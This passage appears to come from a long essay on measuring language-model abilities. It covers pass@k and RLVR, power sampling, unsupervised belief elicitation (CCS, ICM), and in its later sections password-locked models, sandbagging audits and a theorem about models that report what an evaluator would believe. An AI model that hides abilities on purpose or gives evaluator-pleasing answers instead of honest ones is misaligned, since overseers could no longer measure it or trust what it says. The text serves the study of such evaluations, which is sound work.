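After 150 steps, the differences at *k* = 256 were small, and the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500. The loss became clear only with more training.

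Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. As further evidence, they report that a trained 7-billion-parameter model could solve 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and that its base model could solve all 19 and four others. For two problems, they also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the base model's more probable responses.

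### Guessers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being right on each attempt. In 1,024 attempts, its chance of being right at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems, a random guesser would find about 19 right answers, as many as the trained model. The guesser contributes no knowledge, so all the knowledge comes from whoever picks out the right attempts. Choosing one of 1,024 attempts can convey up to 10 bits of information, which is enough to supply the whole answer, since an answer between 0 and 999 contains slightly less than that.

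Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues report a real case of this in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025). On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a model not trained with RLVR reached a pass@k of 100 percent at 8,192 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100 percent on any problem the model has a nonzero chance of solving.

Yue and colleagues knew about this risk and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. This is good evidence that the base model was not just guessing, but the sample is small, and soundness can be hard to judge. One response they print as an example of correct reasoning is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of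 certain items. It sets up the right equation, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later takes 437 + 2 × 234 to be 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right.

Even requiring sound reasoning doesn't rule out success by guessing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores the prompt and picks each piece of text at random, with every piece equally likely. Given enough attempts, it will produce any answer, including a flawless proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, it would take about 10²⁵ attempts on average to produce a particular five-piece text. Harding and Sharadin conclude that UNIFORM has almost no abilities, and that an ability requires reliable success that is not a coincidence.

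Every language model approaches UNIFORM as the temperature rises without limit, because all pieces become equally probable. Harding and Sharadin treat the temperature and the sampling procedure as background conditions rather than part of the model. An evaluator who could choose any temperature and any number of attempts would therefore have to credit every model with every answer short enough for it to write.

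This also weakens the idea that a solution was "already in" the base model. Without a top-p cut-off, a language model gives every text a probability above zero, so in this sense the model contains every solution. The claim is informative only if the number of attempts is limited. Yue and colleagues defend 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic limits. These are sensible in practice, but nothing about reasoning makes 1,024 attempts the boundary of what a model can do.

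### Counting only sound or reliable success

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. Because there were too many solutions to read by hand, another language model judged them. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every *k* up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test because it came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

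However, the more attempts the judge checks, the more likely it is to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly approves 1 percent of flawed solutions has a 63 percent chance of approving at least one if it checks 100 of them. Wen and colleagues therefore had their judge check each solution several times and also reported results that required unanimous approval. Their measure still needs an oracle, which must now recognize sound reasoning as well as right answers.

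Dragoi and colleagues instead require reliability, counting the problems on which at least a given share of a model's attempts are right. On five kinds of problems that were harder than or different from the training material, their starting model got at least 20 percent of its attempts right on 14.9 percent of the problems, and at least 80 percent right on 1.1 percent. After training with a standard RLVR method, those figures rose to 22.7 and 12.0 percent. Guessing among 30 possible answers would meet neither threshold. Scoring still requires the answer key, but the key is no longer used to select one correct attempt from thousands.

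### Retests in 2026

The crossing of the two curves is less certain than it first appeared. Estimates for neighboring values of *k* come from the same attempts, so a visible crossing can easily be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four fell behind their base models in the raw numbers, but only one of these crossings was statistically supported, and that support disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons.

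The limit on response length also affected the result. At 8,000 tokens (pieces of text), 30.6 percent of one base model's responses were cut off, compared with 12.2 percent for its trained version, DeepScaleR. Unfinished responses usually count as wrong. The curves did not cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but without statistical support, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically supported.

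On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model by about 2 percentage points at *k* = 128. The evidence did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had trained it for unusually long, hoping to extend its range. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

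Yang found that the losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After the ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models tested, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model had sometimes solved. This was often the answer the base model had already given most frequently.

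Rare successes are easy to lose in training. If a model has a 1 percent chance of producing a particular solution on each attempt, 256 attempts (*k* = 256) will include it about 92 percent of the time. Training usually draws far fewer attempts per problem, and with only eight, it misses the solution about 92 percent of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to the absence of such solutions from the training samples, combined with training's general tendency to make probable responses more probable.

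Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add that an overall loss can hide gains on some problems. During ordinary training, some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved before no longer were. Longer training made the overall loss worse. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@256 on two benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed.

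They then designed a method that concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved. On AIME 2025, this method raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3 percent to 63.3 percent, whereas a standard method lowered it to 46.7 percent. This suggests that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though the gain amounts to three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the new method only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

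*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the contrast between new abilities and more reliable old ones. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 0.7, it completes a 20-step solution less than once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the model succeeds in 36 percent of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now often solves a problem it almost never solved before.

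Studies of the models' internal states have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning emerged only during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since the studies measured different things.

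I think much of the dispute is about what "ability" means. If one success in 256 attempts is enough, RLVR adds some abilities and removes others, but if success must be reliable, it clearly adds many. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies train with RLVR.

### Better answers without labels

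If RLVR mainly makes probable solutions more probable, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of each next piece to a power, while power sampling raises the probability of the whole response to a power. In the invented example, power sampling with a power of 4 gives the answer 12 in 60 percent of cases, compared with only 16 percent at the corresponding temperature of 0.25. A low temperature favors method B because it is the more likely start, but power sampling also accounts for method B then splitting into two less probable answers.

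Exact power sampling would require the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly cutting a draft at a random point, writing a new ending, and using the model's probabilities to decide which version to keep. This generates about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single final response per problem.

| Percent correct | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
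|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling the base model at a low temperature was enough to get about two thirds of the gain from RLVR on MATH500. This is better evidence than pass@k that the base model could already solve these problems, because nobody used the correct answers to pick among its responses.

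Karan and Du did use the answer key in a small way, since they chose the power of 4 because it gave the highest accuracy. But a single number for a whole benchmark can't encode the answers to 500 problems, and accuracy was fairly stable for all powers above 2. The choice may make the scores slightly too high, whereas pass@k uses the key separately for every problem.

Later results are mixed. Power sampling makes probable responses more probable, which helps only where those responses tend to be right. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a much faster version that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried power sampling on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and found almost no benefit. Power sampling got 13.8 percent right on the 2025 exam, compared with 13.3 percent for greedy decoding, and did slightly worse than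 greedy decoding on earlier exams. More of its responses also ended in repetition or without an answer.

### Which answer is the model's own?

Pass@k doesn't show which answer a model gives. In the invented example, pass@10 is at least 96 percent whether the key lists 12, 15 or 18 as correct, so only the key singles out one of the three.

In Boghossian's terms, unlimited attempts with an oracle exclude error, but the evaluator has to know the right answers to set this up. Evaluators can use greedy decoding and majority voting without knowing the answers, but these methods don't exclude error. If the right answer is 18 and the model most often answers 12, more votes only make it more certain that 12 will win. Yue and colleagues decided against majority voting because it can miss right answers that a model produces. This makes sense for measuring a model's potential, but a method that never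 attributes a wrong answer to the model can't identify the model's answer.

Greedy decoding is the simplest candidate, and it always gives the same answer. However, that answer can depend on how the response happens to begin, because the most probable opening need not lead to the most probable conclusion. Majority voting avoids this by counting all the responses that reach each conclusion. I would prefer it for questions with short answers, provided the evaluator fixes the temperature in advance rather than choosing it by the score. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 because both kinds of model did best there. For an essay or a proof, someone would first have to decide which responses count as the same answer.

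Sometimes a model may have no single answer. If it gives 12 in 40 percent of attempts, 15 in 33 percent and 18 in 27 percent, those percentages describe it better than any one of the three answers. By contrast, some of the trained models in Yang's study repeated one wrong answer attempt after attempt. Greedy decoding and majority voting would probably both produce that answer, which would be hard to dismiss as a slip.

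## Finding what a model believes without correct labels

Greedy decoding and majority voting need no answer key, but they use only what the model writes, and a model may write something false even when it has better information. Another approach is to look for answers that are consistent with each other. For example, "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" can't both be true, so a model that has a belief about this should treat one statement as true and the other as false. An evaluator can check this without knowing which statement is true. Consistency therefore looks like a favored condition that anyone can state without mentioning the right answers.

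The approach is also useful in practice because nobody can write a reliable answer key for questions that are too hard for people, and a model that learns from people's labels may learn their mistakes too.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS:

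1. Take a large set of yes-no questions and write each one twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its internal state at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for the "No" states. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the last word.
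4. Set up a linear probe that turns each state into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the probe until its average loss over all the questions is as small as possible.

If p⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers and is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero.

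| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For the question about cats, the first row is nearly right and the last row is nearly the reverse of the truth, but they have the same loss.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, one model, UnifiedQA, imitated the bad examples, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS, which reads the model's internal states, went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In cases like this, it seems natural to say that the model knew more than its answers showed.

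The procedure did use the answer key in two places, one of which was deciding which end of the probe's scale means "true". The loss doesn't determine this because it is the same for an answer and its reverse, so Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This is a single yes-or-no choice for a whole set of questions, and they describe a way to make it without labels, using statements joined by "and".

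They also balanced each set so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) argues that CCS may therefore not be truly unsupervised. Balance could matter because the third step of the method subtracts the averages. If the right answer to every question is "yes", all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so this step removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference in the last word.

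### Other patterns with the same consistency

CCS assumes that few features of a text other than its truth satisfy the two conditions in the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions perfectly.

The proof uses any property a question can have, such as an even number of letters. A probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with the property, and do the reverse for the rest. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are dogs birds?" has 12, so this probe answers "yes" to both with zero loss. Kripke's imagined speaker who means quus is just as consistent when she says that 68 + 57 is 5 and denies that it is 125.

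The theorem shows that such probes would be optimal, but not that a linear probe can count letters or that the search would find one that does. Which probe the search finds depends on salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in the model's internal states. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to see whether CCS would find them instead.

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, it perfectly predicted which word ended the prompt.

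A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and included a positive or negative opinion from her, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In a third version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, but did not include her opinion of the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes misclassified these texts but did well on other topics.

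These probes may have detected something other than Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second version may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. Either way, the probe found a feature that was consistent and unrelated to the review.

They also tried three ordinary prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. But they saw no principled reason to treat any one of these prompts as the right way to find out what the model knows. Picking the prompt with the highest accuracy would again require correct labels.

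CCS's success may not have come from consistency. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, pointed out that standard methods did about as well once each question had been written with both answers. One of them finds the direction in which the differences between the paired states vary most, without checking whether probabilities add up. This suggests that truth was already the most salient difference in the original sets of questions.

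Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix CCS by sorting the pairs into groups and normalizing each group separately, which removes features like "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues expected a deeper problem to remain, because a model that predicts internet text needs to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are also consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not single out the model's own beliefs.

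### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that is consistent and in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The method doesn't use a probe. The team was mostly at Anthropic and included Collin Burns, who had developed CCS.

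The score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. An example in the paper has four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

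The probabilities in this table are invented, and natural logarithms give the sums.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The first three rows contain no contradictions, so consistency alone would not distinguish them. The first row scores highest because a model that has read a lot of human text can continue it most easily. In the last row, each label is easy to predict because all the others are the same, and only the contradictions lower its score.

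Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight examples labeled at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. ICM keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely the bigger the drop and the longer the search has run. The search can correct early mistakes by returning to an example and changing its label. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt.

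They tested this on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. The tasks were to recognize correct solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), true answers to questions (TruthfulQA), and the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Percent correct | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on one person's label per example | – | – | 65.5 |
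| Fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuned on ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

People do badly at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators averaged 60 percent, while ICM and training on correct labels each got about 80 percent right. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

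Wen and colleagues then designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". The instructions asked only which poem was better, and the poem that mentioned the sun was always labeled as better. ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that ICM can elicit a concept only if the concept is already salient to the model, and the way the model judges poems has nothing to do with the sun.

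ICM's score of 50 percent means it failed to recover the answer key, but it may still have found out which poems the model considers better. The score alone can't show whether ICM missed the model's opinion or found one that differs from the key.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which components of ICM mattered. The group included Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind ICM. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93 percent of the improvement from using many correct labels, depending on the task. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so much of the improvement must have come from showing the model what kind of task it was doing.

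Part of the original weakness may have come from a space at the end of the prompts. Llama models tend to continue with a number after a space, and removing it improved the results. When the group added two more components, reusing the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions between them, they recovered 83 to 100 percent of the improvement without ICM's direct search for labels that predict one another. Reusing predictions may have a similar effect to that search, however.

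Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment, because the rule for contradictions grouped answers by their true labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, and the rule required them to have the same label. A model that labeled one of them as wrong would therefore get the other three right automatically. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the 90.9 percent, because Wen and colleagues had found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without any rule about contradictions.

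The group could not reproduce some of the original results, even with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Only someone with the answer key could have detected the drop and stopped the search at 75 percent.

The original tests also shared favorable conditions, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, replacing ICM with repeated reuse of predictions, which takes less compute.

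When the data contained a feature more salient than truth, the methods usually picked up that feature instead. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched each statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

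Another test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to answers about the value judgments as to answers about the mathematics. High confidence and consistency are therefore not even a reliable sign that a question has a right answer.

### Whose view is it?

Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that a model could represent many consistent sets of beliefs held by other people. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used this idea in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They ran ICM on survey questions while telling the model to answer like people in a particular country or supporters of a particular American party. They then used the resulting labels as examples for predicting the group's answers to other questions.

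On one survey of political opinions, predictions based on ICM labels were right 81.9 percent of the time, and those based on the group's real answers were right 81.0 percent of the time. On a survey across countries, the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 percent. When Mahbub and colleagues made the labels less coherent but kept them just as accurate, the predictions were right about eight percentage points less often on both surveys.

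Coherence matters, but it doesn't show that a set of labels is the model's own view. The same model produced coherent labels for Democrats and for Republicans, and where the two sets disagree, at most one can be its own view. The instruction determined which set the search found. Without an instruction to speak for anyone, the search still returns the view the model can most easily continue, which may be that of a typical writer.

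Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical explanation of why such methods work, in which the missing supervision comes from the model's original training text. They prove a lower bound on accuracy that is best when the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. If this explanation is right, coherence should lead to the truth where the training text is a good guide to it. Coherent labels should also include any misconception that is common and fits well with everything else people write.

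They compare the search to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they agree. Philosophers have long debated whether beliefs that support one another in this way are circular, and the same worry applies to ICM's score. Suppose a model gives each of two labels a probability of only 0.01 on its own, but 0.99 once it has seen the other. ICM scores each label given the other:

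ln 0.99 + ln 0.99 ≈ −0.02

Qiu and colleagues instead score the labels in sequence, so the first one gets no support from the second:

ln 0.01 + ln 0.99 ≈ −4.6

ICM gives this pair almost the highest possible score, much as each claim in a conspiracy theory seems convincing to someone who already accepts the others. The sequential score also accounts for how improbable the pair was to begin with. This removes the circular support, but the starting probabilities still come from human text.

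In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose identifying a model's beliefs by uniformity and use, as well as by accuracy and coherence. Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, and use means that the representation affects what the model does. The use criterion would exclude a pattern that a probe can detect but that has no effect on the model's behavior. But it would not necessarily exclude Alice's opinion, which a model may well use to predict what comes next.

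### Accuracy as evidence and as definition

Nearly all of these studies evaluate a method by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Whether this brings back the circularity depends on what the method is supposed to find.

Testing a method against an answer key gives ordinary evidence about whether it produces correct answers. The method may still do worse on questions nobody can check, as the tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest.

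Accuracy is indirect evidence that a method finds what a model believes, because relying on it means assuming that the model's beliefs are true. That assumption is safe for a question like whether cats are mammals, and a method that gets such questions wrong is probably not reading beliefs. But suppose a model has false beliefs about 20 of 100 harder questions. A method that read its beliefs perfectly would score 80 percent, while one that read what the model expects experts to say might score 95 percent. An evaluator who chose by accuracy would pick the second method, even though the first is the one that reads beliefs. If the evaluator then called the second method's output "what the model believes", they would be defining belief partly by the answer key.

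Even a small choice, such as which layer to probe, can depend on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues reported the CCS result from whichever layer gave the highest accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues picked a layer in a similar way. Choosing a layer this way uses very little information about the individual answers, but it favors layers where the probe agrees with the correct labels over layers where it might find a mistaken belief.

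Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which are the ones the model considers most probable. They prove that even flawless feedback on a model's answers during training cannot guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. Until such a situation arises, a model that reports what the evaluator would believe gets the same feedback as an honest one. In their example, a model is trained to judge whether programs are correct, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may have learned either to recognize correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem is about training, but a benchmark of questions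 that people can check also cannot distinguish an honest model from one that reports what people would believe.

An evaluator can identify a model's beliefs without an answer key by defining them through the model's behavior. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says in its usual role as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers checked for consistency by sampling five responses to each question. Their definition allows for false beliefs, but they discarded every question the assistant answered falsely because they wanted to test whether detectors could recover knowledge. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open whether a detector that passed would also recognize a false belief.

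Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, come closer to testing this. They asked models for the same judgment in different ways, for example with "yes" and "no" or with "A" and "B", and found that the models' internal states differed mostly along a few directions. They could find these directions without labels and remove them from a probe. On negated questions about whether a response was safe, an ordinary probe scored 0.480 and a probe with the directions removed scored 0.891, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

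The probe was trained on correct labels, so these scores don't settle whether it reads beliefs. In another version, however, Jang and colleagues trained it on the model's own answers to the plain question, right or wrong. It could still recover those answers when negating the question made the model express the opposite judgment. This version identifies the model's judgment by its answer to the plain question rather than by correct labels, so researchers need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the plain question to the negated one. One possible reason is that a negated question adds a step between making a judgment and expressing it, which researchers can test.

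## Abilities hidden on purpose and recovered by training

Researchers testing an elicitation method usually don't know what the model can do, so they have nothing to check the result against. One solution is to give a model an ability, hide it, and see whether the method recovers it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid language models' abilities by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. They also trained the models to answer badly after a long list of wrong passwords, including "Be careful when reading these questions.", so it is unlikely that the password worked just by making the models more careful.

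They say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the capability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French dictionary is not. The password is clearly reasonable by this standard because it contains no code or mathematics. Anyone can see this without looking at the scores, which makes the password an unusually clean favored condition.

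### Bringing the ability back

The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU set, and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On every task except MMLU, the weak model they imitated had 1 billion.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On the three tasks that require long responses, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

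Recovery was incomplete in two situations. In the critique task, the models never reached their password-unlocked level, probably because reinforcement learning had made the hidden critiques better than those in the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their password-unlocked level, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The second result matters when a model's abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

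If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognize them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In the simplest version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model had few successes to reinforce, and it failed when the locked model produced random text.

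*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) later tested password-locked models and models locked by a second technique, circuit breaking. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites it as further evidence that training on a few examples recovers password-locked abilities. The auditing study, led by the AI Security Institute, included two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, called Cedar and Oak. Its rules required that the password give no information about how to solve the task.

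A single correct demonstration from a stronger model fully restored both models' performance on the tasks where they were locked. Changing the prompt was unreliable. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, but here it mostly lowered their scores. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies had often used training material much more similar to the test.

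A recent method switches off parts of the network instead of training it. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer MMLU questions wrongly. They compared how the activity of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, varied together under this instruction and under an honest one. They then switched off the small share of heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered accuracy under the honest instruction by at most 1.25 percentage points. Choosing the heads required no correct answers, but it did require an instruction under which the model already performed well.

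### What the hidden ability proves

When reinforcement learning fails on a locked model, a missing ability can't be the reason, because the same weights still produce good answers when given the password. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who sees no improvement can't tell whether the method or the model is weak. With a locked model, the evaluator knows the ability is there before testing the method, which is knowledge the ideal-conditions analysis lacked.

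This has been shown only for models whose abilities were hidden on purpose, and abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small models that applied chains of simple functions to four numbers. Models that learned the functions and the lock together from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the functions first and the lock later.

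They also warn that they trained the good answers into most of their models for the experiment, so those answers may be more salient than abilities hidden by accident. A method's success on locked models is therefore weaker evidence that it works on ordinary failures of elicitation than that it works on deliberate ones.

Training can also raise a model's score more than the password does. On a set of computer-security exercises, the password improved Oak's score by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration improved it by about 35. Removing the lock can account for only 13 of those points. The rest may have come from an ability that the password did not bring out, or from something the model learned from the demonstration.

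### Packed glasses and live wires

Philosophers have a similar problem with fragility. A fragile glass may survive a blow because packing inside it masks the fragility, so being fragile can't simply mean that the glass would break if struck.

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described another kind of counterexample, a machine he called an electro-fink. It is attached to a dead wire and makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Because current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, a definition of the same kind would wrongly count the wire as already live. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire dead at the first touch, much as a circuit breaker does. A disposition is finkish if testing for it would remove it, and the lack of a disposition is finkish if testing would supply the disposition.

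Fine-tuning could uncover an ability the model already had, or it could create one the model lacked. We can't tell which happened from the score after training, since the model gives right answers either way.

David Lewis proposed a better definition in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it already has an internal property that, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The fragile glass has such a property before anyone strikes it, but the dead wire does not yet have the property that would make current flow. By this definition, a model had the ability before fine-tuning if the part of the network that produces the right answers was already there. A password-locked model meets this condition because the password activates that part without changing any weights.

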